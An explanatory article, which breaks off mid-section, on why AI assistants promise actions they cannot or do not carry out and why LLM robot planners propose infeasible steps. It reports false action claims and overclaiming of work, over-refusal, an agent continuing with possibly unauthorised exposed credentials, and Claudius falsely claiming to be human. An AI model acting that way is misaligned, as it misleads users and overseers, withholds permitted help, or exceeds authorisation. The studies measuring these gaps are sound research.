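# Gaps between what an AI says it will do and what it can execute

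## What decides whether an AI can do what it says?

AI systems built on language models routinely describe their own actions. A chat assistant promises to follow up, a planner for a household robot lists the steps for clearing a table, and a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and run the tests. Whether such a statement is true depends on what the system can do and what it actually does. The study of gaps between what these systems say and do draws on the philosophy of language and on research into multiagent systems, in which programs from different makers interact. Philosophers of language have asked since the 1960s what a speaker takes for granted in making a promise, and multiagent researchers needed a public test of whether one program had kept its commitments to another.

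### One request, three assistants

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To do more, it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. If the harness offers tools, the model can return a *tool call*, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as create a reminder with a given time and text. The harness carries out the request and passes the result back, and the model may act again. A model running in this loop is an *agent*. The harness also records the tool calls and their results in an *action log*, which the model does not write.

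Suppose a user types "remind me tomorrow at nine". One assistant has no scheduler. Its model returns "Sure, I'll remind you at nine", the harness displays the sentence, and the program stops until the user writes again, so no reminder arrives. A second assistant has a scheduler, but its model returns the same sentence without calling the scheduler, and again no reminder arrives. In a third assistant, the model calls the scheduler before it replies. The harness stores the reminder, returns a confirmation and logs both, and the user's phone buzzes at nine the next morning.

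All three users have read the same words, so they can't tell from the text which assistant they have. They would have to check the harness to see whether it has a scheduler, and the log to see whether the assistant called it.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this reminder as its main example. It describes an assistant by its *affordances*, the things its tools and runtime let it do (for a robot, one would add its body). Besides tools, it lists four properties of persistence: whether the assistant can act after its turn ends, whether it can schedule later actions, whether it keeps memory across sessions, and whether it can place an obligation on someone else, for instance by opening a ticket for human staff. A turn is everything the assistant does between receiving a user's message and handing back control. The paper notes that developers normally describe the tools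 to the model but almost never tell it whether it will run again. A model that promises a nine o'clock reminder without a scheduler may therefore have had nothing in its input to show that it could not keep the promise.

### Four meanings of "can"

"Can the assistant remind me?" can mean at least four things, and the answer may be yes for three of them and no for the fourth.

An AI may fail to do what it says because its model lacks skill. For example, the scheduler works and the request is simple, but the model miscounts the days and books the reminder for Saturday instead of Friday. An assistant with no scheduler fails because it lacks an affordance. It can't book the reminder, even though its model might write a flawless call in a harness that had a scheduler.

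Sometimes the task itself is impossible, however good the model or its tools, such as setting a reminder for 31 April. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

The last reading concerns permission. Suppose an assistant finds a colleague's calendar password in a shared file and could use it to put the reminder in that colleague's calendar. The assistant has the skill and tools it needs, and the task is possible, but nobody has authorised the action. Unlike lacking any of the other three, lacking permission wouldn't stop the assistant, so "I'll put it in her calendar" would still come true. Chen and colleagues cite a serious case from OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that a proposed use of exposed credentials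 might be unauthorised, but the activity continued anyway.

Chen and colleagues distinguish whether a task can be done from whether a particular agent does it. The feasibility *f*(τ) of a task τ is 1 or 0 and depends on the task's requirements and the available environment. Success *c*(τ, *M*, *H*) also depends on the model *M* and its harness *H*. If *f* is 1 and *c* is 0, the task was possible but this agent failed at it. Contradictory or badly under-specified requests also get an *f* of 0, because no way of completing them would be warranted. A narrower definition is better for judging promises: an action is *feasible* if some sequence of steps open to the agent achieves it, whether or not the agent finds that sequence.

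Each step has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and the agent can't tell whether some of them hold until it checks. A customer-service agent may not learn that an order belongs to someone else until it opens the order. If it has already answered "I'll exchange that for you", the statement was wrong from the start, though the agent couldn't have known that from the request or its list of tools.

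### What a promise takes for granted

In John Searle's theory of speech acts, promising is something a speaker does by talking. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Introduction to the theory of speech acts*, hold that the point of a promise is to commit the speaker to doing something. A promise also has *preparatory conditions*, which the speaker presupposes in making it, and one of them is that the speaker can do the act. Their evidence is that nobody can consistently promise a thing while denying the ability to do it, as in "I'll remind you at nine, though I have no means of doing so."

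On this account, preparatory conditions are states of affairs that must hold in the world, and they need not be psychological. This makes the theory easy to apply to software, because an engineer can establish that the promise of the assistant without a scheduler is faulty by looking at its tools, without considering what the model believes, if it believes anything. Searle's earlier list of nine conditions, from 1969, is harder to apply because, as Mendoza describes it in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising*, it has no separate clause for ability. The speaker must intend the act, and that intention entails a belief that the act is possible. A sincere speaker who is mistaken about their own powers satisfies that clause, so Mendoza objects that sincerity does not guarantee that anyone can fulfil the promise.

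A promise that the speaker cannot keep may not count as a promise. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish speech acts that fail outright, as when someone without the office tries to excommunicate a person, from acts that succeed but are defective. They add that an act can still succeed when some of its preparatory conditions are unmet, but not others, so one could argue that the assistant without a scheduler promised nothing. Even so, the user has relied on what it said and not set an alarm.

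Research on multiagent systems moved the emphasis from the speaker to the relation between speaker and hearer. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* is committed to the creditor *y*, within a group *G* whose norms settle disputes between them, to bringing about the condition *p*. In the example the assistant is the debtor, the user is the creditor, and *p* is the arrival of a reminder at nine. (The word "commitment" also serves for the statement that sets up this relation.)

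Singh requires that one judge *p* by the facts. Committing to make the sky green has different conditions for success from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, "a reminder will reach you at nine" differs from "you will feel that somebody has arranged a reminder", and an assistant with no scheduler produces only the feeling. A debtor can create a commitment just by speaking, but generally cannot discharge one that way unless the commitment was to say something, so the reply "Done, reminder set" does not discharge the commitment if no reminder exists.

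In *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti (2002) represent a commitment as a data object, for use by programs that cannot inspect one another's internal states. A request such as "remind me tomorrow at nine" creates a precommitment, and the answer "sure" makes it active. The commitment is fulfilled when its content comes true and violated if the time runs out first. Only the creditor, here the user, may cancel it. Singh lets the debtor, here the assistant, cancel too, subject to the rules of the group. Under the stricter scheme, an assistant that announced at eight o'clock that it had no scheduler would still be bound until the user released it. Fornara and Colombetti also hold that one cannot directly commit somebody else, which counts against an assistant that says "a colleague will call you back" when it cannot reach a colleague.

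None of this tests, when the debtor makes a commitment, whether the debtor can keep it. The empty promise of a reminder would count as an active commitment all night and become a violated one at nine. Singh had come closer in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, where a speaker who promises something claims that it will happen, that the speaker intends it, and that the speaker can make it happen. Tang and colleagues turn the claim of ability into a test. A commitment passes only if the agent has some execution path that performs the action when it falls due and within its time window. Otherwise it is an *empty commitment*, which the test can identify as soon as the agent makes it.

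Calling software a debtor need not imply that it has moral duties. Singh's later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, distinguishes commitments from obligations partly because only obligations carry a moral connotation. Without that connotation, a commitment is a public record of what one party may expect of another, which is enough to compare what an AI says with what it does.

### Where words and actions part

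The same essay separates practical commitments, about what the debtor will do, from dialectical ones, about what the debtor claims is true. "I'll remind you at nine" is practical and "the reminder is set" is dialectical. A task can go wrong at the start, at the end, or in between. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records of each coding agent session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its closing report. The model generates the plan and the report, while the harness records the log. Together with the harness's configuration, these records are enough to distinguish five kinds of gap.

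| Gap | In the reminder example | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible when said (empty commitment) | "I'll remind you at nine", with no scheduler | The sentence and the configuration |
| Possible but never set in motion (unanchored promise) | The same sentence, with a scheduler that the model does not call | The sentence, the configuration and the tool calls of that turn |
| Started but abandoned | The agent checks the calendar for clashes and stops before creating the reminder | The plan and the log to the end of the task |
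| Done differently | The agent promises a phone alert and adds a line to a notes file | The plan and the log to the end of the task |
| Reported but not done | "Reminder set", with no successful call behind it | The report and the log |

Tang and colleagues further divide empty commitments into three kinds. In the first, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" without access to email. In the second, the action is due when the agent is not running and nothing can start it, as with the reminder. In the third, a third party must take the action, and the agent cannot instruct them. A promise that depends on the user, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", is sound even for the simplest chat assistant, because the user's next message starts the program again.

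In many deployments, the agent runs only when the user writes. If it ends its turn without calling the scheduler, it can make the call later only if the user happens to come back before nine, so Tang and colleagues require the call within the same turn. To test whether a promise is anchored, they check only that the agent called the right kind of tool. They don't compare the details of the call with the promise, so a reminder mistakenly set for nine in the evening would pass.

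Gaps that appear after the agent starts work are harder to judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count the kinds of action an agent planned but never took and, separately, the kinds it took without planning to. Neither is necessarily a fault. For example, an agent should skip creating a reminder if it finds that the calendar already contains one. The user has reason to complain if the change mattered and the agent didn't mention it. Checking this requires the request and the final report as well as the log.

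A *false action claim* is a statement that an action is done when no tool call did it. It can occur in a single reply, as when an assistant says "I've saved that" but saved nothing. *Overclaiming* is the same fault in the final report of a longer job, where some of the reported work never took place. Detecting either normally requires checking the log, but if an assistant has no tools, its configuration is enough to establish that "reminder set" is false.

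Logs record only the calls that the harness made and the results that came back. A scheduler can return a confirmation and then lose the reminder, so a log can show success for a reminder that never arrives. When an action has effects outside the software, somebody still has to check whether they happened.

An assistant may also understate what it can do. For example, one with a working scheduler may say it can't set reminders. Declining a request it could properly have carried out is called *over-refusal*. This matters when evaluating fixes for the other gaps, because an assistant could avoid all empty promises by declining every request.

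### Lying and ordinary failure

If an assistant says "reminder set" and no reminder exists, a log can prove the statement false without settling whether the assistant lied. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. By that definition, someone who wrongly but honestly reports that the enemy has weapons has not lied. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies by inventing a hiding place for a comrade, who turns out to be there.

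An insincere promise, the counterpart of a lie, is defined by Searle and Vanderveken as one the speaker does not intend to keep. Such a promise is not always empty, because the speaker may be able to keep it easily. People can also sincerely promise things they cannot do. Singh describes an intermediate case, in which an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger and cannot have the goal of seating them all, but it may firmly believe that enough of them will stay away. Singh declines to call this deception.

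Applying any of this to a language model requires a view about what the model believes and intends. Singh argued, long before such models existed, that the theories of belief and intention available at the time could not uniquely determine an agent's mental states, even with full knowledge of how the agent was built. That was a reason to base the meaning of messages between programs on public commitments, and it is a good reason to classify gaps by configuration and log. A charge of lying would need further evidence, such as the model writing in its reasoning that no reminder existed and then reporting one. The definition of lying is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to count any behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information. On that view, whether the model lied would depend on what its training had shaped the reply to do,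 rather than on what the model intended, and a log would not show either.

Ordinary failure lies at the other extreme. A coding agent says that it will fix a bug, edits the file, runs the tests, sees them fail and reports that they failed. The task was feasible, the agent attempted it as promised, and its report matches the log. The user still has a bug, but the agent hasn't misled them about it. If the agent had reported that the tests passed, the code would have been no worse, but the report would have been overclaiming.

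## Do assistants promise follow-up work that nothing will carry out?

Commercial assistants have promised work that they could not do. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes an editor at a technology site who gave ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables and asked for a spreadsheet. ChatGPT promised a download link in its next message. An hour later the editor asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT answered "About 2–3 hours". Nothing had arrived by the next day, when ChatGPT wrote that it could not work in the background after a turn ended. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user with memory problems describes realising, sometimes weeks later, that promised work had never arrived.

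One reply can contain both a false action claim and an empty commitment. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a journalist asked ChatGPT's voice mode for a ten-minute timer. It replied that it had started the timer and would say when the time was up, but half an hour later there had been no alert. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a known issue and confirmed that the voice model had no timer. When a user played Altman's statement to ChatGPT, it still said it had one.

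ChatGPT's ability to keep such a promise depends on the type of chat and the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the scheduler does not work in voice chats or locked chats. Free users can choose only a window such as "morning", because exact times require a paid plan. ChatGPT can therefore keep the promise "I'll remind you at nine" when a paying user types the request in an unlocked chat, but not when the same user asks in a voice chat.

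### Checking promises against tools

News stories and forum posts show that assistants make empty promises, but not how often. To measure that, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise of later action. Of these, 93 ask for reminders. The rest ask the assistant to watch for an event, have a person call back, deliver something later, or remember a fact for the next conversation, with 50 requests of each kind. The researchers first searched two public logs of chatbot conversations, but no requests from the logs passed review, because people mostly asked chatbots to produce text. They instead took 140 requests from voice-assistant commands and customer-support data, and made the other 153 from templates.

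Each request went to models in five setups. In the first, the model has no tools. In the second, it has a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets it act later. The other three each add one ability to those tools: scheduling tasks and reminders, saving notes that last between conversations, or opening tickets for human staff. No setup has email or a telephone.

The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, assigns the model the role of either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional utility company. In half the runs, it also states what the model can do after its turn ends. In the rest, the model gets only its role and tools, as in most real deployments. Four small open-weight models (models anyone can download), each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, produced 23,440 replies in total.

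An automatic checker labelled every reply. First, a language model picked out each promise about what would happen after the turn and recorded who would act, what would trigger the action, and which abilities it required. The model was not given the setup, so the absence of a scheduler could not influence what it counted as a promise. It ignored statements such as "I can help you set reminders", and it set aside offers and promises that depended on the user's next message. The checker then used fixed rules to compare each promise with the setup.

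| Promise | What it requires | Type of failure if the setup lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A scheduler | Temporal |
| "I'll tell you when the test run finishes" | A scheduler that can wait for an event | Temporal |
| "I'll remember your allergy next time" | Memory that lasts between conversations | Capability |
| "I'll email you the summary" | Email, which no setup has | Capability |
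| "Someone will call you today" | A way to open a ticket or escalate the case | Agentive |

If the setup has the required ability, the rules mark the promise as unanchored unless the model called a suitable tool. A language model judges feasibility only when a promise needs an ability outside the list or when the first model's detection of a promise was uncertain.

The checker uses another prompt to answer five yes-or-no questions about the whole reply, such as whether it claims an action that no tool call performed and whether it declines the request. The checker then assigns one label. Failures take precedence, so a single empty promise makes an otherwise helpful reply a failure. A reply that declines a request the setup cannot serve, or explains how the user can arrange it, counts as a *deferral*, which is a good outcome, unlike over-refusal.

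Two people labelled 300 of the replies without seeing the checker's verdicts. On the 100 replies that both labelled, they agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The checker's agreement with them was lower, at 0.70. It caught 92% of the replies they considered failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures in their judgement. The rest were typically replies that the checker treated as empty promises but the two people read as deferrals or clarifying questions. The raw failure rates are therefore probably too high.

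### How often models failed

The four small models failed in 45.9% of their replies when they acted as general assistants with no tools and no information about the runtime. The failures were empty commitments in 37.2% of replies and false action claims in 8.7%. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3.

Removing the checker's false alarms lowers the average to 31.5%. Tang and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because it leaves out failures that the checker missed. They seem to have assumed that false alarms are as common for assistants without tools as in the whole labelled sample, since 31.5% is close to 45.9% multiplied by the checker's precision of 69%.

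Failure rates varied widely by type of request. Across both roles, models without tools failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time but 19% of requests to watch for an event. Almost all of the memory requests came from templates, which raises the average. On the voice-assistant commands alone, the models failed 26.2% of the time, or 18.0% after the same correction for false alarms.

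Adding a scheduler reduced the general assistant's failure rate to 14.8%. The rate was 28.8% with a memory tool and 23.7% with a ticket tool. Each tool prevented empty promises only about work it could do, so models with a scheduler still promised to send emails or remember preferences. In 10.4% of replies, models with the memory tool said they had saved something when they had not.

As support agents, the models failed less often, in 30.6% of replies without tools, but more of their promises were on behalf of other people. Statements such as "A colleague will call you" made up 27.3% of their promises, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. A company that deploys a support chatbot without a ticketing tool can expect it to promise callbacks that no employee knows about.

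A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, and 81.6% of its replies were deferrals. It made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across all conditions. But GPT-6.1 Sol also ran the checker, so it judged its own replies, and the human labels cover only the four small models. It used some reasoning, while the small models had theirs switched off. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, but the comparison can't show how much is due to the model's greater ability.

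All these rates apply to requests chosen to elicit a promise, and such requests used to be rare. Tang and colleagues also sampled about 49,000 ChatGPT replies from 2023–24, when the assistants in the logs had no tools. They ran the checker on the 6,569 replies with wording typical of a promise or a claim, such as "I'll" or "saved", and on 1,994 of the rest, chosen at random. From the results, they estimated that the checker would flag 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People then examined 49 of the flagged promises and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were lines in stories, emails or role-play that the user had asked for, or plans for the reply itself. This suggests a true rate of about 0.4 per 1,000.

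### What three remedies gain and cost

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The simplest adds a few facts to the system prompt. An assistant without tools is told that it runs only when the user writes, cannot act between messages, does not remember past conversations and cannot contact anyone. A "capability card" adds instructions to the facts. For a model with a scheduler, for example, the instructions are to call the tool at once if the user wants something done later, and never to promise an action it has not scheduled.

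The third remedy leaves the prompt unchanged and runs the checker on each finished reply. If the checker finds a failure, the same model rewrites the reply to remove the promise or false claim and explain what the user can do instead.

| Remedy (general assistant) | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Unanchored promises with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
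| None | 46% | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| Runtime facts | 25% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Capability card | 5% | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The unanchored promises column shows the share of feasible promises needing a tool call that were unanchored, excluding replies that mainly ask the user for a missing detail. Over-refusals are a share of the requests the scheduler could serve.

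Stating the facts nearly halved failures when the assistant had no tools, mostly by turning promises into deferrals. When the assistant had a scheduler, stating the facts did not reduce failures, and unanchored promises appeared to increase, though the confidence interval for that change just includes zero.

This makes sense because the facts correct a mistaken assumption about whether the model can act later. A model that has a scheduler and says "I'll remind you at nine" hasn't made that mistake. It could keep the promise by calling the scheduler, but it doesn't make the call, and the facts don't tell it to. The capability card explicitly does, yet the share of unanchored promises still did not fall, and over-refusals more than doubled. The small models seem to have enough information about the tool but don't reliably use it, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the model itself would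 have to change.

That habit differs between models. Llama 3.1 failed in half of its replies without tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77% of its replies with a call. The other three models did so in fewer than half. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which deferred most often without tools, also declined to set reminders when they could have. GPT-6.1 Sol left only 1.2% of its feasible promises unanchored, and it often asked for details before acting.

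In this experiment, the turn ended as soon as the model sent a message without a tool call, which left no chance to correct an omission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model calls a tool to end its turn, which lets the harness check for pending work before the turn ends.

Many of the failures that remained when models had a scheduler involved memory requests, not neglect of the scheduler. Across both roles, models with a scheduler failed on 62% of memory requests and 3% of reminders. Even when the prompt stated that the model did not remember past conversations, it failed on half of the memory requests.

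Rewriting gave the best results overall, although it raised over-refusal by five points in the memory setup. It never adds a tool call, so a user whose assistant didn't use its scheduler gets an honest message but still no reminder. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so failures it missed do not appear in either count. In the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol read every reply from a much smaller model, and a business that chose the small model to save money might not want to pay for that.

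In a longer deployment, a model also contradicted its prompt's description of it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to its prompt, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was digital, and Andon Labs staff could do physical tasks for it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 1 April Claudius nevertheless told customers it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

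When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or make deliveries, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later claimed, also falsely, that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Delivery by Andon Labs staff might have been feasible, since Claudius could request their help. The episode began the day before, when Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, so it is weak evidence of how well a stated fact works in ordinary use.

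Claudius also failed to keep to plans it could have carried out. It announced that it would eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

### Remembering to act when the time comes

Some assistants can now work while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced "dots" in September. These agents, available on some paid plans, continue working between conversations, and in October OpenAI began letting them text users unprompted. Such an agent may be able to follow through when it says "I'll keep an eye on it."

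If an agent has stored a reminder for nine o'clock, the harness delivers it, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Other promises require the agent to notice the right moment to act while it is working on something else, an ability psychologists call *prospective memory*.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) uses a simulated week of 80 steps to test whether agents act on pending tasks when they are due. At each step the agent reads a short scene, chooses how to continue an everyday activity, and decides whether any pending task is due. One task is to take asthma medication at 21:00, and another is to book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent checks the clock, its email or another source. The simulation also cancels or reschedules some tasks and includes wrong actions as lures.

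The score combines missed tasks and wrong actions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP is the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN is the number of due actions it missed. An agent that takes six of ten due actions, plus two that are not due, scores 12/18, or 67%.

Across eight models, a plain agent averaged 60.0%, and one that kept a to-do list averaged 62.8%. The best setup let the agent turn on a periodic reminder to check for new information, and averaged 65.1%. (The abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but the results for individual models list it at 79.1%.) One small model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for nearly three quarters of the average gain from the optional reminder, and three of the eight models did worse with the reminder available.

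Scores fell when agents checked more often. When the harness prompted every agent every 30 minutes, wrong actions rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models, and the average score fell to 57.8%. Giving a coordinating agent three helpers increased the number of checks from 106 to 1,661 but lowered the score to 45.2%. Under every arrangement, agents caught at most 17% of the tasks whose cues were in hidden sources other than the clock. These results come from one simulated week and from models that OpenAI and others have since improved on.

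In PM-Bench the agent is given tasks, whereas *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model offers a relevant reminder without being asked. For instance, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk, talks about other things, and later writes "I've arrived." A helpful assistant would remind the user about the cello.

When the researchers asked directly about such facts, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). But its success at giving unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to under 40% as the conversations grew, so it often failed to mention a fact when it was relevant, even though it could retrieve it.

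In a variant closer to a promise, the user's earlier message also asked for a heads-up. On cases like the cello, this raised GPT-4.1's success from 57.4% to 100%. But if the user's last message also asked for something else, success was only 60.2%, and in conversations of 40,000 tokens it was 40.7%. An assistant can therefore accept a task and still fail to do it because the user asks another question when the task is due.

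Stronger reasoning led to more reminders, including unnecessary ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave 98% of the reminders it should have given in the simplest cases, and 93% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, or the situation no longer called for a warning, it correctly stayed silent in only 44% of cases. GPT-4o stayed silent in 83% of those cases but failed to give more than a third of the reminders users needed.

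Storing old messages and searching them for relevant ones did not help, because "I've arrived" shares no words with a remark about a cello. With GPT-4.1, this kind of search lowered overall accuracy from 60% to 52%. A system that kept important facts permanently in the prompt reached 62%.

Even an agent that remembers its task may no longer have permission to do it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that permission given last week for a scheduled action may have lapsed by the time the action is due. According to the survey, the few relevant benchmarks test whether an agent recalls a stored constraint, but not whether it can tell that its permission has lapsed.

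## Why do language-model planners propose steps that a robot cannot carry out?

Whether an assistant has a scheduler rarely changes during a conversation, but what a robot can do changes whenever the robot or something near it moves. A gripper that could pick up a cup can't once it is holding a plate. A person or language model planning a robot's steps in advance therefore has to work out what the robot will be able to do at each step.

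### A plan that breaks at the fourth step

Suppose a user asks a one-armed kitchen robot to put the milk away. The milk is on the counter, the fridge is closed, and the robot stands at the table with an empty gripper. A language model proposes the six steps below. They seem plausible because a person can hold the milk in one hand and open the fridge with the other.

Checking a plan means comparing each step's preconditions with the current facts, then updating those facts with the step's *effects*, the changes it makes.

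| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the counter | Clear path | Yes | Robot is at the counter |
| 2. Pick up the milk | Robot at the counter, milk within reach, gripper empty | Yes | Gripper holds the milk |
| 3. Go to the fridge | Clear path | Yes | Robot is at the fridge |
| 4. Open the fridge | Robot at the fridge, gripper empty | **No, the gripper holds the milk** | None |
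| 5. Put the milk inside | Robot at the fridge, gripper holds the milk, fridge open | No, the fridge is closed | None |
| 6. Close the fridge | Robot at the fridge, gripper empty, fridge open | No | None |

The robot could do the task by opening the fridge first and then fetching the milk. Step 4 would have worked if the robot had reached the fridge with an empty gripper. It fails because of what the robot did two steps earlier, so checking each step on its own would not reveal the problem.

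Planning researchers describe a task by its states, its actions, a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G* and a function γ. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes γ(*s*, *a*) as the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, which is undefined if the preconditions of *a* do not hold in *s*. A plan is *executable* if γ is defined at every step, and *valid* if it also ends in *G*. The milk plan is not executable, because γ is undefined at step 4. A plan to walk around the kitchen would be executable but not valid.

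The same plan could fail for other reasons. If someone has finished the milk, step 2 refers to an object that isn't there. If the milk is behind a row of pans, the arm may be unable to reach it without hitting something. If the robot has never learned to open doors, it cannot carry out step 4. The robot may also stop half a metre short of the counter while the planner continues as if it had arrived, so the gripper closes without grasping anything.

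Text contains little information about most of these facts. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) observes that plans made purely in language often aren't based on numerically consistent physics. Such plans can therefore make sense as instructions but violate limits of geometry, joint movement or contact.

### Plans that people approve and a simulator rejects

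In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested both whether language models' plans made sense and whether they could be executed. They gave the models one sample task with its plan, followed by the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast". They ran the plans for 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities with 42 basic actions. A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognised every step and every precondition was met. Ten people separately judged whether the steps would complete the task.

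| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, with each step translated | 73% | 66% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

GPT-3's plans got better ratings than those written by people, who had used an interface that allowed only the simulator's actions. Yet the simulator could run very few of GPT-3's plans. It could run more of GPT-2's, mainly because GPT-2 often ignored the new task and repeated the sample plan.

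The 8% figure understates how often GPT-3's plans made physical sense, because plans could also fail over their wording. A plan could fail because it included taking milk from a closed fridge, or because it used "open TV" where the simulator required "switch on TV".

To make the plans executable, Huang and colleagues replaced each proposed step with the closest in meaning of 47,522 permitted steps. They added the replacement to the prompt before the model wrote its next step. The prompt also included a sample task chosen for its similarity to the new one. These changes raised GPT-3's executability to 73% but lowered its correctness to 66%, so restricting a planner to possible steps can produce a plan that runs but doesn't complete the task. Some proposed steps combined several actions and had no good equivalent, and some plans ended early, partly because the simulator lacked an action they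 needed.

GPT-3 also had no information about the particular home. The sample plan showed how to phrase a step, but not whether the fridge contained any milk.

### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

A planner restricted to a list of permitted steps won't propose skills that the robot lacks, but it can still propose "pick up the apple" when no apple is in view. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) added an estimate of what the robot could do at that moment. Its system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen.

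SayCan considers every skill in the robot's repertoire and multiplies two numbers. The first, p(ℓ | *i*), is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description ℓ as the next step for instruction *i*. The second, p(*c* | *s*, ℓ), is the estimated chance that the robot will complete the skill from its present state *s*. The robot then carries out the skill with the largest product:

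p(*c* | *s*, ℓ) × p(ℓ | *i*)

Multiplication is appropriate if a skill that succeeds advances the task with probability p(ℓ | *i*) and a skill that fails never advances it. The system estimates the chance of success using reinforcement learning, which trains it with rewards. Each attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected reward equals the chance of success.

Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

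| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model alone would have had the robot pick up a sponge it couldn't see. SayCan has the robot find one first, then adds that step to the prompt and scores every skill again. Once the sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might get the highest score, at 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

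Ahn and colleagues asked three people to judge whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and separately whether the robot achieved it.

| Test | Correct plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot had trained (101 instructions) | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen (the same instructions) | 81% | 60% |
| Tasks with drawers (21 instructions) | 100% | 33% |

Without the estimate of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. Translating free text into the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done, gave 74%. The estimate helped most on 11 instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the current state of the robot and kitchen. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the estimate and 18% without it.

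Every plan for the drawer tasks was correct, but the robot still failed at two thirds of the tasks because its drawer skills did not work reliably in sequence.

The product also ignores how a step affects later ones. At the counter, "pick up the milk" would score well for both usefulness and feasibility, even though the robot will then be unable to open the fridge with its gripper full. SayCan might still recover at the fridge by choosing to put the milk down. It did something similar when it fetched chips from a drawer, putting them on the counter to free its only arm to close the drawer.

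SayCan also adds each chosen skill to its prompt whether or not the skill worked. The next estimate may reflect a failed grasp if the camera shows it, but the language model receives no report of the failure. According to Song and colleagues, a later system called Inner Monologue addressed this by returning feedback to the model while the robot worked. Wrong estimates caused 35% of SayCan's errors, and the language model caused the other 65%, often by stopping after the first of two objects.

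### Planning first and acting step by step

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that an agent did worse when it chose one action at a time, even though it could look at each result before choosing the next action. They tested this without a physical robot, using 50 planning tasks written in text, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and moving patients between hospital beds. Forty of the tasks had a solution. A formal model, hidden from the language model, checked every action.

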